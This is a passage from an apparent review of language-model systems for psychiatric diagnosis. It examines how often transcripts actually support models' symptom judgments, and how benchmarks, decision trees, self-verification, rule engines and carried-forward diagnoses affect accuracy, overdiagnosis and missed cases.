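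Most cells lacked sufficient evidence, whether or not the participant's questionnaire or rating-scale score indicated the symptom. The share was 76.0 percent when the score indicated a symptom and somewhat higher, at 91.7 percent, when it indicated none. A difference in this direction is expected because absence is harder to establish.

Evidence was sufficient in 74.1 percent of PDCH cells and 1.9 percent of E-DAIC cells. Because E-DAIC supplies 79 percent of all cells, the overall figure mostly describes that collection and is not evidence that five in six symptom judgments in ordinary psychiatric practice lack support.

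The most likely explanation is that the interviews had different purposes. A psychiatrist making a diagnosis asks about sleep, appetite and guilt because the diagnosis depends on them. A general conversation about distress may never cover these symptoms, even though participants report each symptom directly on the PHQ-8. PDCH transcripts are also much longer, with a median of 276 speaking turns compared with 60 in E-DAIC.

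The collections also differ in language, rating scale and preparation, so other explanations are possible. Xu and colleagues had a language model reformat the E-DAIC transcripts and did not independently verify that this preserved their meaning. The models that judged the evidence also differed, with Gemini judging most of the English cells and none of the Chinese ones.

A score that the transcript doesn't support may still be accurate. For example, someone may circle "nearly every day" on a questionnaire item about sleep but not mention the problem in the interview. EviDial measures only what a reader could justify from the transcript, and a system working from the transcript has no other evidence.

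### Correct predictions without support

If the evidence is so often missing, a model that scores well must sometimes be right for other reasons, such as having learned which answers are common. If most people in a dataset report no sleep problem, a model that always predicts "no sleep problem" will usually be right on that dataset, but it may be wrong much more often in a clinic where insomnia is common.

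A model can also use clues other than the patient's own statements. When Lin gave models only the interviewer's side of the conversation, they still identified participants who screened positive for depression slightly better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.59. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with a positive screen above one without, and guessing gives 0.5. Interviewers tend to ask follow-up questions when someone reports a problem, which would explain this result.

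Xu and colleagues measure such cases with the unsupported-correct rate (UCR):

UCR = (U + D) / (N − R)

U is the number of predictions that match the questionnaire or rating-scale score but have absent, partial or conflicting evidence. D is the number that match the score although sufficient evidence supports the opposite answer. N is the number of planned predictions, and R is the number whose evidence state could not be settled. The paper also reports the unsupported share among correct predictions alone, which is always at least as large as the share among all planned predictions.

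For example, when asked directly, GPT-5-mini made predictions for a test set of 87 cells. Of these predictions, 52 matched the score, but 42 of those 52 lacked support. Its UCR was therefore 48.3 percent (42 out of 87), and 80.8 percent of its correct predictions were unsupported.

The full test used three small models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus, with four ways of asking:

1. **Direct:** The model predicts whether the symptom is present, and may decline to answer.
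2. **Evidence first:** The model must also find a decisive quotation and check its subject, time and scope before judging.
3. **Sufficiency gate:** The model makes a prediction, and a separate check blocks it if the transcript does not contain enough information.
4. **Structured:** The model lists the evidence, assigns an evidence state and gives an answer only if the state is sufficient.

When asked direct questions, each model was correct on 52 cells, though not the same 52. All three were correct on 42 cells, but only eight of those had sufficient evidence for the models' answer. The evidence was partial or absent in 28 and supported the opposite answer in six. Agreement among all three models and the score therefore usually occurred without enough evidence in the transcript, even though it would normally look like strong confirmation.

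Requiring a quotation did not help. The UCR ranged from 47.1 to 54.0 percent across the three models, compared with 48.3 to 49.4 percent for direct questions. If an interview never covered sleep, a model should decline to answer because no suitable quotation exists. Yet Gemini answered about 90 percent of cells and GPT-5-mini about 82 percent. The models apparently accepted quotations that looked relevant, as happened with stomach spasms in MAGI's record.

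The sufficiency gate produced the lowest UCR, between 20.7 and 40.2 percent, mainly because the models answered fewer questions. They gave an answer in only 34.5 to 67.8 percent of cells, and 69.2 to 77.8 percent of their correct answers were still unsupported.

With the structured method, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 47.1 percent of cells, while Gemini declined only 1.1 percent. However, 96.9 percent of Gemini's correct answers lacked support. Gemini had to list and classify its evidence before answering, so putting the evidence first is not enough to produce supported answers if the model then misclassifies it.

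Across methods, between 69.2 and 96.9 percent of correct predictions were unsupported. But evidence was insufficient in 82.8 percent of the benchmark's cells, so about 83 percent of a model's correct answers would be unsupported if they were spread randomly across the cells. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the results are what one would expect if the methods differed mainly in how often they encountered missing evidence. The experiment shows convincingly that accuracy on these interviews is a poor guide to whether the evidence supports a prediction, but it does not show that the models ignored evidence when they had it.

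The test was also small, with 87 cells and one run for each combination of model and method. The confidence intervals are wide. For direct questions, GPT-5-mini's UCR could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 59 percent. Xu and colleagues have not yet reported results for larger models or repeated runs, and a more capable model might be better at recognizing inadequate quotations.

### Whether models can apply the tests

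EviDial's evidence states came from the judgments of three language models (versions of Gemini, Qwen and Claude). A statistical method called latent class analysis combined these judgments, estimating each cell's true state from the pattern of answers. The models gave 5,240 valid judgments for 2,744 cells, an average of fewer than two per cell.

Xu and colleagues tested the judges on transcripts they had edited so that the right answer was known in advance. In one edit, they added a remark about another person's symptom to a transcript that already contained good evidence about the participant, so the correct state was still "sufficient". In another, the participant took back the only supporting statement, so the correct state became "absent". The pass mark was 85 percent.

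| Test | Claude | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Time | 12 of 64 | 16 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Scope | 1 of 35 | 10 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| Withdrawal | 4 of 36 | 6 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

No model came close to the pass mark. The best result on any group of edits was 20 of 61, for edits that should have changed how much support the evidence gave. Technical problems, including mismatches between the instructions and the program that checked the answers, explain some of the failures, but accuracy was still below the pass mark after repairs. Some of Qwen's votes are also missing. Human annotators recovered the intended states 80 to 92 percent of the time, so the task was reasonable.

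The models had particular trouble recognizing when patients denied a symptom. When Xu and colleagues inserted a clear denial, Gemini recognized it as sufficient evidence of absence in 10 of 16 valid judgments, and Claude in none of five. The same weakness affects the main results, where none of the 2,744 cells ended up with sufficient evidence that a symptom was absent. That is hard to believe for several hundred interviews. Every correct "no" in the model test therefore counted as unsupported, including any based on a plain denial.

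Agreement between the judges is only modestly reassuring. In an earlier panel, all five model judges agreed on 73.1 percent of 5,283 cells. Xu and colleagues calculated the panel's participation ratio, which uses the correlations between judges to estimate how many separate sources of information a panel contains. For five judges, the ratio ranges from 1 if they are identical to 5 if they are unrelated. The panel scored 1.40, so its five judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

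The ratio can't show whether the judges shared the same mistakes, because accurate judges also agree with one another when they respond to the same facts. Xu and colleagues give the example of five judges who each make independent errors 5 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. These judges would have a ratio of about 1.38, almost the same as the panel's. Distinguishing accuracy from shared error requires comparing the judges with an outside standard.

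Xu and colleagues made that comparison on a small scale. Two people labeled 120 cells without seeing the models' answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The human labels matched the combined model labels in 76.5 percent of cells, with most disagreement over conflicting evidence and evidence of absence. When Xu and colleagues used the human labels to rescore the overlapping part of the model test, the average share of correct predictions that were unsupported fell only from 81.8 to 79.1 percent. This human check is the best reason to believe the main finding, which would otherwise be in serious doubt because of how the judges performed on the edited transcripts. But the check covers about 4 percent of the cells, too few to confirm the exact figures.

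### An audit by trained interviewers

EviDial had to work out after the fact what each interview supported. *AnchorSIPS* (Oliveira, Fong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by setting the labels before generating the interviews. Its dataset contains 10,000 synthetic interviews modeled on the Mini-SIPS, a short clinical interview for people who may be at risk of psychosis. A program first sets the patient's symptoms, the diagnosis and the questions. A language model then writes the patient's replies but cannot change the labels. Each label comes with the conversation turns that support it.

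Even this procedure produces some labels that the transcript does not support. The program assigns a full set of details to each symptom a patient has, such as how often it occurs and how distressing it is, but the interviewer does not always ask about every one. Details left out of the interview appear only in the hidden case description. Models averaged an F1 of 0.173 on details with direct support, where F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and incorrect content. They averaged 0.013 on unsupported details, which is appropriately low because a model could only have guessed them.

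Oliveira and colleagues tested seven models on 200 of the interviews. The models accurately identified which symptoms patients had confirmed, with F1 scores from 0.949 to 1.000. They were much worse at citing the turns that supported their judgments, where the best score was 0.290. Part of that gap arises because the reference includes only the patient's reply, so a model that also cited the interviewer's question lost points. A more lenient measure counts a judgment as grounded if it is correct and at least one cited turn overlaps the reference, but the best model, GPT-5.5, still reached only 0.178.

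Ministral 8B, a small model, scored highest on the final diagnosis of attenuated psychosis syndrome (milder or early psychotic symptoms) but among the lowest on citing evidence. A high diagnostic score therefore does not guarantee reliable citations. All the models had to complete the entire form in a single pass, and a system that extracted the evidence in separate steps might do better.

Oliveira and colleagues also checked whether people would accept the links in the dataset. They asked three researchers with training in psychosis-risk interviews to review 15 records, each covering one type of symptom in one interview. The reviewers saw short excerpts and rated whether these supported six criteria:

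- the symptom is present
- it currently occurs at least weekly
- it has begun or become worse in the past year
- it causes distress
- it affects the person's functioning
- the evidence supports the stated decision about other explanations, such as stress, poor sleep or drugs

The reviewers answered "yes", "partly" or "no", giving 270 ratings in total. They usually judged that the excerpts supported the labels, most clearly for worsening and distress. But pairs of reviewers gave the same rating only 57.0 percent of the time. Oliveira and colleagues do not report a kappa, and since "yes" was the usual answer, chance alone would account for much of that agreement.

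The excerpts were least convincing on functioning and alternative explanations. These correspond to DSM-5's impairment and exclusion criteria, and a short quotation is poor evidence for either. "I hear whispering when I'm alone" shows that a patient has an unusual experience. To decide whether lack of sleep explains it, a reviewer needs to know how the patient was sleeping when it began, whether it continues after a good night's sleep, and what else was happening at the time. That evidence may be spread across the whole interview, so a system that attaches one sentence to each criterion will leave most of it out.

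## From criteria to a diagnosis

After judging each criterion, a system has to combine the judgments into a diagnosis. The symptom list is simple to apply because the rule is a count. Exclusion criteria are much harder because they depend on what caused the symptoms, the patient's whole history and which other disorders could explain them. Developers have left this step to a language model's own reasoning, to decision trees written by experts, or to a separate program. The choice determines what a clinician can inspect.

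### The depression rule as a formula

Let s₁ to s₉ be the nine symptoms of depression in the manual's order, each equal to 1 if the patient had it during the same two weeks and 0 if not. The rule for major depressive disorder (MDD) is then:

MDD = (s₁ + s₂ ≥ 1) ∧ (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉ ≥ 5) ∧ B ∧ ¬X ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬M

The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". B is the distress or impairment criterion. The other letters are the exclusions: X is a substance or medical cause (criterion C), P is a psychotic disorder that better explains the episode (criterion D), and M is a manic or hypomanic episode that counts under criterion E.

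The first two conditions make up Criterion A, which 227 symptom combinations satisfy. There are 126 ways to choose five symptoms from nine, 84 ways to choose six, 36 to choose seven, 9 to choose eight and 1 to choose all nine, for a total of 256. Of these, 29 include neither depressed mood nor loss of interest, since there are 21 + 7 + 1 ways to choose five, six or seven symptoms from the other seven. Excluding them leaves 227.

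A program that evaluates this formula is as consistent as DIAGNO was, but its inputs come from judgments about what the patient said, and errors in those judgments accumulate. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of detecting each of a patient's symptoms, independently of the others. For a patient with exactly five symptoms, the chance of detecting them all is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. In the other 41 percent of cases, the system counts fewer than five unless it also records a symptom the patient doesn't have.

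Patients with more symptoms are much safer. If the system never adds a false symptom, the chance of a count below five is:

| Symptoms the patient has | Chance that the count falls below five |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 7 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 0.5% |

The core requirement is another weak point. If a patient has only one of the first two symptoms and the system misses it, it cannot diagnose the disorder, however many other symptoms it finds.

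False additions cause the opposite error. If the system also records each absent symptom as present 10 percent of the time, a patient with four symptoms will reach a count of five or more in 29 percent of cases. For a patient with exactly five symptoms, false additions sometimes make up for misses, which raises the share of cases that reach five from 59 to 71 percent. About one in six of the cases that reach five do so only because of a symptom the patient does not have, and someone checking only the final diagnosis would mark them as correct.

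Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a patient who answers vaguely may cause several misses at once. If all five misses always occurred together, the 41 percent would fall to 10 percent. But 90 percent detection may be optimistic. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, the best models rated 72 percent of items correctly across three simulated interviews, and GPT-5.1 reached 81 percent on the depression case. Those figures include items for absent symptoms, so they are not detection rates. A system that did detect 81 percent of symptoms would miss at least one of five in 65 percent of cases. Early-career clinicians in the study averaged 79 percent on the same depression case, so compounding errors are a problem for clinicians too.

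### Why exclusions are harder than symptoms

A patient with seven symptoms can still qualify if the system misses two of them. Exclusion criteria don't allow for such errors, because a single wrong judgment about past mania changes the diagnosis. Consider patients who have exactly five symptoms and meet the other criteria. If the system in the example also judges each of criteria B to E correctly 90 percent of the time, it gets all five symptoms and all four criteria right for only 39 percent of these patients.

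Exclusion criteria also connect disorders to one another. A system cannot settle criterion D for depression without considering schizophrenia and related disorders, which have their own exclusion criteria. *MentalBench* (2026) represents the DSM-5 rules for 23 disorders as a graph, which its developers built with help from a psychiatrist and a second expert. The graph has 174 links for telling disorders apart and 158 links for the disorders' own symptoms and symptom groups.

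Each comparison in the graph gives when a clinician should consider it, the main difference between the two disorders, and the rule that separates them. For example, a depressed patient who also has delusions could have major depressive disorder or schizoaffective disorder. The diagnosis depends on whether the psychotic symptoms have persisted for at least two weeks without the depression. A transcript could describe the depression and the delusions in detail but not include this timing.

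The developers used the graph to generate 24,750 synthetic cases. Of these, 6,525 omit the fact that separates two disorders, so the correct answer is to name both. Another 13,050 include that fact and have only one correct answer. Current models did well when asked directly about DSM-5 rules, but often failed to recognize whether a case left two diagnoses possible or only one. A model with this weakness may choose a diagnosis when it should ask another question.

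The test simplifies the problem by offering four options and exactly two correct answers whenever the evidence is incomplete. A real patient might have both disorders, neither, or one that is not on the list.

*MoodAngels* (2025) uses GPT-4o to break the manual's discussion of similar disorders into short statements that a system can compare with a patient's record. One statement lists rapid speech, racing thoughts, distractibility and less need for sleep as signs of bipolar disorder in adults. Short statements are easy to check, but they can leave out details needed to tell disorders apart, such as timing. For example, distractibility also occurs in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where it is long-standing, whereas in bipolar disorder it comes with distinct episodes.

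### Matching symptoms to disorders

A system can avoid the formula altogether by looking for disorders that resemble the patient's description. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, describe a tool that does this in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, extracts a list of symptoms from the clinician's text.
2. The system converts each symptom into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar phrases near each other, and retrieves the 10 to 30 closest entries from a database of DSM-5-TR symptoms and criteria.
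3. GPT-3.5 checks these entries for negation and exclusion conditions and keeps the ones that match.
4. The system looks up the disorders linked to the matching entries and ranks them.

The published workflow has no step that counts symptoms toward a threshold or checks that a patient meets every criterion of a disorder. Low mood, poor sleep and fatigue occur in many disorders, so matching them can suggest a diagnosis but not establish one. The clinician receives a ranked list and has to apply the criteria separately.

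Wang and Jiang tested CapyEngine, ChatGPT-4o and three clinicians, one of them a trainee, on 35 questions from medical and psychology licensing exams. ChatGPT-4o was significantly more likely than CapyEngine or the clinicians to include the correct diagnosis in its top five or top ten. The clinicians also did better than CapyEngine in the top five, but most differences in the first choice were too small to establish with 35 questions. The DSM-5-TR database therefore did not give CapyEngine an advantage over a general chatbot, although CapyEngine's older language model may partly explain this.

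CapyEngine's accuracy was 0.14 lower for its first choice than for its top ten, compared with a gap of 0.69 for ChatGPT-4o. Wang and Jiang interpret the smaller gap as more consistent ranking. CapyEngine does usually rank the correct diagnosis near the top when it lists it at all. But a system that never listed the correct diagnosis would have no gap, so the gap is of little use in judging whether a clinician should trust the list.

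Some of the questions may also be a poor test of DSM-5-TR. One lists "ego-dystonic homosexuality" as an answer option, although the APA removed that category from the DSM in 1987.

### Letting the model reason in prose

MAGI's diagnosis agent leaves the whole decision to a language model but guides it through three phases, called symptom anchoring, diagnostic synthesis and evidence binding. Bi and colleagues call this method Psychometric Chain-of-Thought, or PsyCoT. The model applies the diagnostic rule during diagnostic synthesis, when it confirms that the patient has enough distinct symptoms, including any core symptom the disorder requires.

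The phases follow the structure of the formula, but the model carries them out by writing text. Bi and colleagues describe no separate program that counts the symptoms or prevents the model from changing a rule.

The published anxiety record changes a DSM-5 rule by describing disturbed sleep as "secondary evidence". DSM-5 has no such category for generalized anxiety disorder, so disturbed sleep either counts as one of the three required symptoms or it doesn't. A reader might accept the phrase as clinical judgment, but a program that counted symptoms would have no way to use it.

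The printed record covers exclusions least. Bi and colleagues say that screening for a negative medical history ruled out alternative explanations, but the printed excerpt has no entry for substances, medical conditions or other mental disorders. A clinician would need to see those judgments, particularly because Bi and colleagues acknowledge that PsyCoT needs further work for patients with several disorders.

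*Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (2025) describes a method in which the model analyzes the symptoms, the criterion and, in a separate part of its answer, the exclusion criterion before giving a final diagnosis. A second stage compares the answer with a graph of DSM-5 facts and calculates a confidence score, part of which measures logical consistency.

This second stage could catch a claim that contradicts the manual, such as a symptom assigned to the wrong disorder. It is less useful for deciding whether an exclusion applies to a particular person. The graph can include fatigue as a symptom of depression, but it has no information about whether an underactive thyroid caused that person's fatigue.

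Other systems record even less about the criteria. In *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025) train three language models on conversations between psychiatrists and patients, and each model proposes a diagnosis. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, compares the proposals and makes the final decision. A reviewer can see whether the three models agreed, but agreement does not show that the patient had five symptoms or had never been manic.

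### Following expert decision trees

A decision tree takes some of this freedom away from the model. *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California, San Francisco, compared trees with direct questions. It used vignettes, short written descriptions of patients, from the *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases* book, and trees from the *DSM-5-TR Handbook of Differential Diagnosis*, a guide to telling similar disorders apart.

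*AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that used 93 vignettes and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the direct approach, a model read the vignette and listed the diagnoses it considered likely. In the tree approach, it answered a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time, and its answers determined the next question and eventually the diagnosis. The researchers used some vignettes to refine the questions and the rest to test them.

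Sarma and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of the book's diagnoses that the model found, and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the model's diagnoses that were in the book. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Measure | Direct question | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76.7% | 70.9% |
| PPV | 40.4% | 65.3% |

The trees greatly reduced overdiagnosis. GPT-4o gave about three wrong diagnoses for every two correct ones when asked directly, and about one for every two when it used the trees. Positive predictive value (PPV) rose significantly in all six experiments.

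Sensitivity fell alongside this improvement. GPT-4o's drop was not statistically significant in this comparison, but the drop was significant in four of the six experiments. PsyCoT also produced fewer false alarms for depression but missed more cases. A clinician reviewing the list can question a wrong diagnosis but may never consider one that is missing.

The trees probably help because they force the model to apply exclusion criteria. A model asked for a list of diagnoses can name depression, anxiety and insomnia for a patient who sleeps badly, worries and feels low. A tree can require the model to check first whether a medication explains the symptoms.

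But the model can still misunderstand the question. While refining the trees, the researchers found that models confused substance use with the side effects of medical treatment and misinterpreted "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts or urges that a person experiences as unwanted and foreign. Dolan reports that the team had to reword the questions repeatedly to correct such errors.

A tree also tolerates errors less well than a symptom count, because one wrong answer can send the model down a branch that never reaches the correct diagnosis. If a path has ten questions and the model answers each correctly 95 percent of the time, independently, it will complete the path without an error in only about 60 percent of cases. But a clinician can check the path by reading the answers in order and stopping at the first wrong one. This is easier than finding the mistake in several paragraphs of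 argument, as long as each answer comes with the evidence for it.

The task was easier than an actual assessment because the vignettes were written to teach diagnosis and tend to include the facts a reader needs. Sarma told Dolan that he expected performance to be "much worse in the real world" and did not consider general-purpose models ready to act as mental health support agents.

### Asking whether one diagnosis explains another

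The same group then tested a simpler way to reduce overdiagnosis. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) compared two standard models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two reasoning models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 106 casebook vignettes with 163 diagnoses in total. The reasoning models generate intermediate text before answering, which the researchers call simulated reasoning.

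Each model first produced a list of diagnoses. In the self-verification condition, the system then took the diagnoses two at a time and prompted the model to assess whether both were necessary or one was better explained by the other. If the model kept only one of the pair, the system removed the other from the list. This step could remove diagnoses but not add them, and it had no effect when a model had listed only one.

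| Model | Approach | Correct | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Basic | 124 | 133 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Self-verification | 121 | 79 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | Basic | 125 | 108 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | Self-verification | 120 | 72 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic | 127 | 86 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Self-verification | 121 | 67 | 42 |
| o3-pro | Basic | 135 | 48 | 28 |
| o3-pro | Self-verification | 126 | 40 | 37 |

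Reasoning models and self-verification each significantly improved positive predictive value, and neither significantly affected sensitivity. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, self-verification removed 54 wrong diagnoses and only three correct ones.

The benefit is much less clear for o3-pro, the strongest model, where self-verification deleted eight wrong diagnoses and nine correct ones. Sarma and colleagues call o3-pro with self-verification the best overall performer, with a PPV of 0.78 and a sensitivity of 0.78. A clinician worried about missed diagnoses might reasonably prefer o3-pro without self-verification, which had a PPV of 0.76 and a sensitivity of 0.82. Sarma and colleagues found no significant evidence that self-verification worked differently in reasoning models, but they caution that the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

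The self-verification prompt, as printed, names the two diagnoses but does not include the vignette, and according to the study, every prompt ran without earlier input. If so, the model had no information about the patient when it decided which diagnosis to remove. It could rely only on general knowledge, such as that major depressive disorder usually makes a separate diagnosis of adjustment disorder unnecessary. Such knowledge is evidently enough to remove many redundant diagnoses, but not to establish which disorder explains a particular patient's symptoms.

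One vignette had no diagnosis, but every model gave it at least one. A single case is weak evidence, but the test has a gap here because nearly all the patients in a casebook have a disorder, whereas many people who complete a screening interview do not. Self-verification cannot correct this error because it always leaves at least one diagnosis on the list.

A clinician reviewing such a system would want to see the deleted diagnoses as well as the final list. The model is prompted to return only the names of the diagnoses to keep, so the record can show that major depressive disorder displaced adjustment disorder, but not why.

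### Putting the rules in a separate program

A developer can also apply the diagnostic rules entirely outside the language model. Kim and Wang did this with constraint logic programming, in which a programmer states the conditions an answer must meet and a general-purpose engine finds the answers that meet them. In their system, a language model translates the diagnostic manual into rules, an expert corrects the rules, and the engine applies them to each patient. Since the language model works on the manual, the system does not have to send it patient data.

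The program receives each current symptom and its duration, such as depressed mood for 5.7 weeks, along with past episodes and how many there were. It then applies rules to check which symptoms have lasted long enough, count the core symptoms and the total, and combine the result with the patient's history.

Kim and Wang encoded four mood disorders from the ICD-11 and tested the rules on 30 hypothetical patients. Two of these patients have identical current symptoms (depressed mood, loss of interest, poor concentration, low self-worth and psychomotor disturbance) for identical lengths of time. Only their histories differ:

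| | Patient 2 | Patient 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Past episodes | One depressive | One hypomanic |
| Reference diagnosis | Recurrent depressive disorder | Bipolar II disorder |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | Single episode depressive disorder | Bipolar II disorder |
| GPT-4o's rules, uncorrected | Single episode depressive disorder | No diagnosis |
| Rules after expert correction | Recurrent depressive disorder | Bipolar II disorder |

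Moving the rules into a program did not improve diagnosis until someone corrected them. Across all 30 patients, GPT-4o's uncorrected rules gave 22 correct diagnoses, the same number as the model gave when asked directly. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 each diagnosed 19 patients correctly when asked directly, but their uncorrected rules were fully correct for only eight and nine, respectively. Gemini's rules also assigned some patients diagnoses of both bipolar I and bipolar II disorder, which exclude each other.

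Kim and Wang added 57 lines to GPT-4o's program and removed 10, taking it from 107 lines to 154. Most of the new lines dealt with a circular definition. GPT-4o had defined a mixed episode, which combines manic and depressive symptoms, as requiring both a manic and a depressive episode. But under the ICD-11, neither of those applies if a mixed episode fits better. The corrected program identifies mixed episodes directly from the symptoms and then excludes manic and depressive episodes. DSM-5 no longer has mixed episodes as a separate category, but a programmer would face similar circular definitions wherever its criteria depend on whether another disorder explains the symptoms better.

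The corrected program's diagnoses matched the reference diagnoses for all 30 patients, but those references came from the researchers' own logic program, which they had checked against the manual. The perfect score therefore confirms that the corrected rules implement the researchers' reading of the ICD-11, but it does not measure how well the system would diagnose people.

Patient 20 has had delusions, disorganized behavior and a sense of being controlled from outside for about four weeks, along with one past depressive episode. The corrected program returns single episode depressive disorder, which the study counts as correct. When asked directly, all three language models gave no diagnosis, which the study counts as wrong. A clinician would want to investigate a psychotic disorder first, but the program contains only mood disorders. Its logic is sound within those limits, but its output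 includes no warning that it leaves out the most important possibility.

Unasked questions create another risk. Kim and Wang use Datalog, a language that treats any fact missing from the input as false. If nobody asks about hypomania, the result is the same as if the patient had denied it. A safer version would withhold a diagnosis of depression until it had an answer about hypomania.

In this design, someone who understands both the manual and the code needs to review the rules carefully only once, because they apply identically to every patient. The facts need review for each patient, because the engine will apply the rules even to a misheard symptom. Kim and Wang supplied the facts by hand, as clinicians did for DIAGNO, so their experiment does not measure errors in extracting those facts from a conversation.

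*From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (2025) describes a related design for conducting interviews. The design converts the SCID-5-RV, a structured interview for DSM-5, into a state machine (a program that moves between fixed stages according to rules). Each of the four target disorders, which include depression, bipolar disorder and ADHD, has its own smaller machine. This suits patients with several disorders, but the machines must share their results so that a past manic episode found by the bipolar machine rules out a diagnosis of depression.

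### Carrying earlier diagnoses forward

Patients at follow-up visits already have a diagnosis, which a rule can use. In *Auditable Longitudinal Diagnostic Alignment for Psychiatric Follow-Up*, Hu, Lei and colleagues (2026) combined the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash with a rule engine. The model interprets clinical notes, while ordinary software extracts questionnaire scores, medications and earlier diagnoses. The engine then applies 19 "soft" strategies and one hard rule to produce the final result. The study is a September 2026 preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

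For each patient, the system marks which of five categories apply: sleep, anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and other psychiatric conditions. These categories are broader than DSM-5 diagnoses. Hu and colleagues compared the system's marks with the categories documented at the current visit for 126 patients whose data they had not used in development.

| System | Agreement on individual categories | All five categories correct |
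|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 85.9% | 54.8% |
| Language model with rule engine | 94.3% | 82.5% |
| Rule engine without the earlier-diagnosis strategy | 86.2% | Not reported |

The engine improved agreement by 8.4 percentage points, but removing the strategy that carries earlier diagnoses forward reduced that gain by 8.1 points. Removing any other soft strategy changed agreement by no more than 0.3 points. A conventional statistical model that used only the extracted data reached 88.9 percent agreement, also better than the language model alone.

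Earlier and current categories were identical in 84.9 percent of the cases that Hu and colleagues could compare. Copying the earlier categories would therefore have been exactly right about as often as the full system was on its test patients. The two rates may not cover the same patients, so they don't establish which method is better. But they make it hard to credit the system with much diagnostic reasoning, and Hu and colleagues describe it as a tool for follow-up and auditing rather than for making new diagnoses.

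Carrying a diagnosis forward is often sensible, since most psychiatric disorders do not change between appointments. It is least useful when the diagnosis should change, such as when a patient treated for depression has a first manic episode. Hu and colleagues did not measure accuracy separately for the 15.1 percent of cases in which the categories changed. A clinician using such a system would need to know whether "depression" came from what the patient said at this visit or from the previous visit's record.

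## What the accuracy figures measure

A diagnostic system's accuracy is the share of its answers that match a set of reference diagnoses. It depends on the system, on what share of the people tested have the disorder, and on how the reference diagnoses were made. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how useful they would be in a clinic.

### MAGI's results by disorder

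Bi and colleagues had two licensed psychologists make diagnoses from 1,002 interviews, then tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-Zero and DeepSeek-R1). Each model read the transcripts under three sets of instructions. It gave only a diagnosis for direct prediction, wrote out its reasoning first in any format for free reasoning, and followed MAGI's three phases for PsyCoT. The ranges below give the lowest and highest Cohen's kappa among the four models.

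| Condition | Direct prediction | Free reasoning | PsyCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.256–0.343 | 0.282–0.374 | 0.535–0.616 |
| Generalized anxiety | 0.690–0.841 | 0.719–0.847 | 0.831–0.941 |
| Social anxiety | 0.467–0.736 | 0.482–0.719 | 0.777–0.914 |
| Suicide risk | 0.259–0.400 | 0.262–0.427 | 0.839–0.942 |

Free reasoning helped very little, but PsyCoT beat direct prediction in 15 of 16 combinations of model and condition. The exception was GPT-4o on generalized anxiety, where kappa fell from 0.841 to 0.831, a difference of about two participants. Results remained weakest for depression. Bi and colleagues treat a kappa above 0.6 as clinically acceptable, and only two of the four models reached that level for depression, both narrowly.

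Readers can use the published precision and recall figures to calculate how many people GPT-4o got right. A false alarm here is a participant whom the model flagged but the psychologists did not.

| Condition | Participants with it | Found, direct | False alarms, direct | Found, PsyCoT | False alarms, PsyCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 66 | 41 | 100 | 29 | 9 |
| Generalized anxiety | 179 | 139 | 3 | 135 | 1 |
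| Social anxiety | 48 | 47 | 30 | 32 | 0 |
| Suicide risk | 87 | 21 | 1 | 81 | 4 |

With PsyCoT, GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms for the three disorders but also found fewer cases. PsyCoT had the opposite effect for suicide risk. When asked directly, the model missed 66 of the 87 participants at risk but was almost never wrong when it did flag someone. Its threshold for "risk" was probably higher than the psychologists', and PsyCoT may have helped mainly by lowering it.

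With a few solved examples in the instructions, GPT-4o's direct predictions of social anxiety reached a kappa of 0.918, compared with 0.851 for PsyCoT. For suicide risk, direct predictions with examples still scored well below PsyCoT, at 0.475 compared with 0.920.

Bi and colleagues do not make it entirely clear whether all 1,002 participants were real. Their abstract and ethics statement describe real people who gave informed consent, but their account of the data collection does not clearly separate these sessions from the simulated ones apparently used to compare interviewers. The diagnostic test probably used real participants, because a set of simulated patients built to represent mental illnesses would be unlikely to include 936 people without depression. If the test did include simulated participants, its scores would mean less.

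### High accuracy with few cases found

With PsyCoT, the four models were between 94.1 and 95.8 percent accurate on depression. Only 66 of the 1,002 participants had depression, so a program that answered "no depression" for everyone would have been 93.4 percent accurate. Without PsyCoT, every model was less accurate than that program. GPT-4o could have missed 37 of the 66 participants with depression and still reached its 95.4 percent accuracy with PsyCoT.

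A system's PPV, the share of its positive results that are right, depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disorder:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

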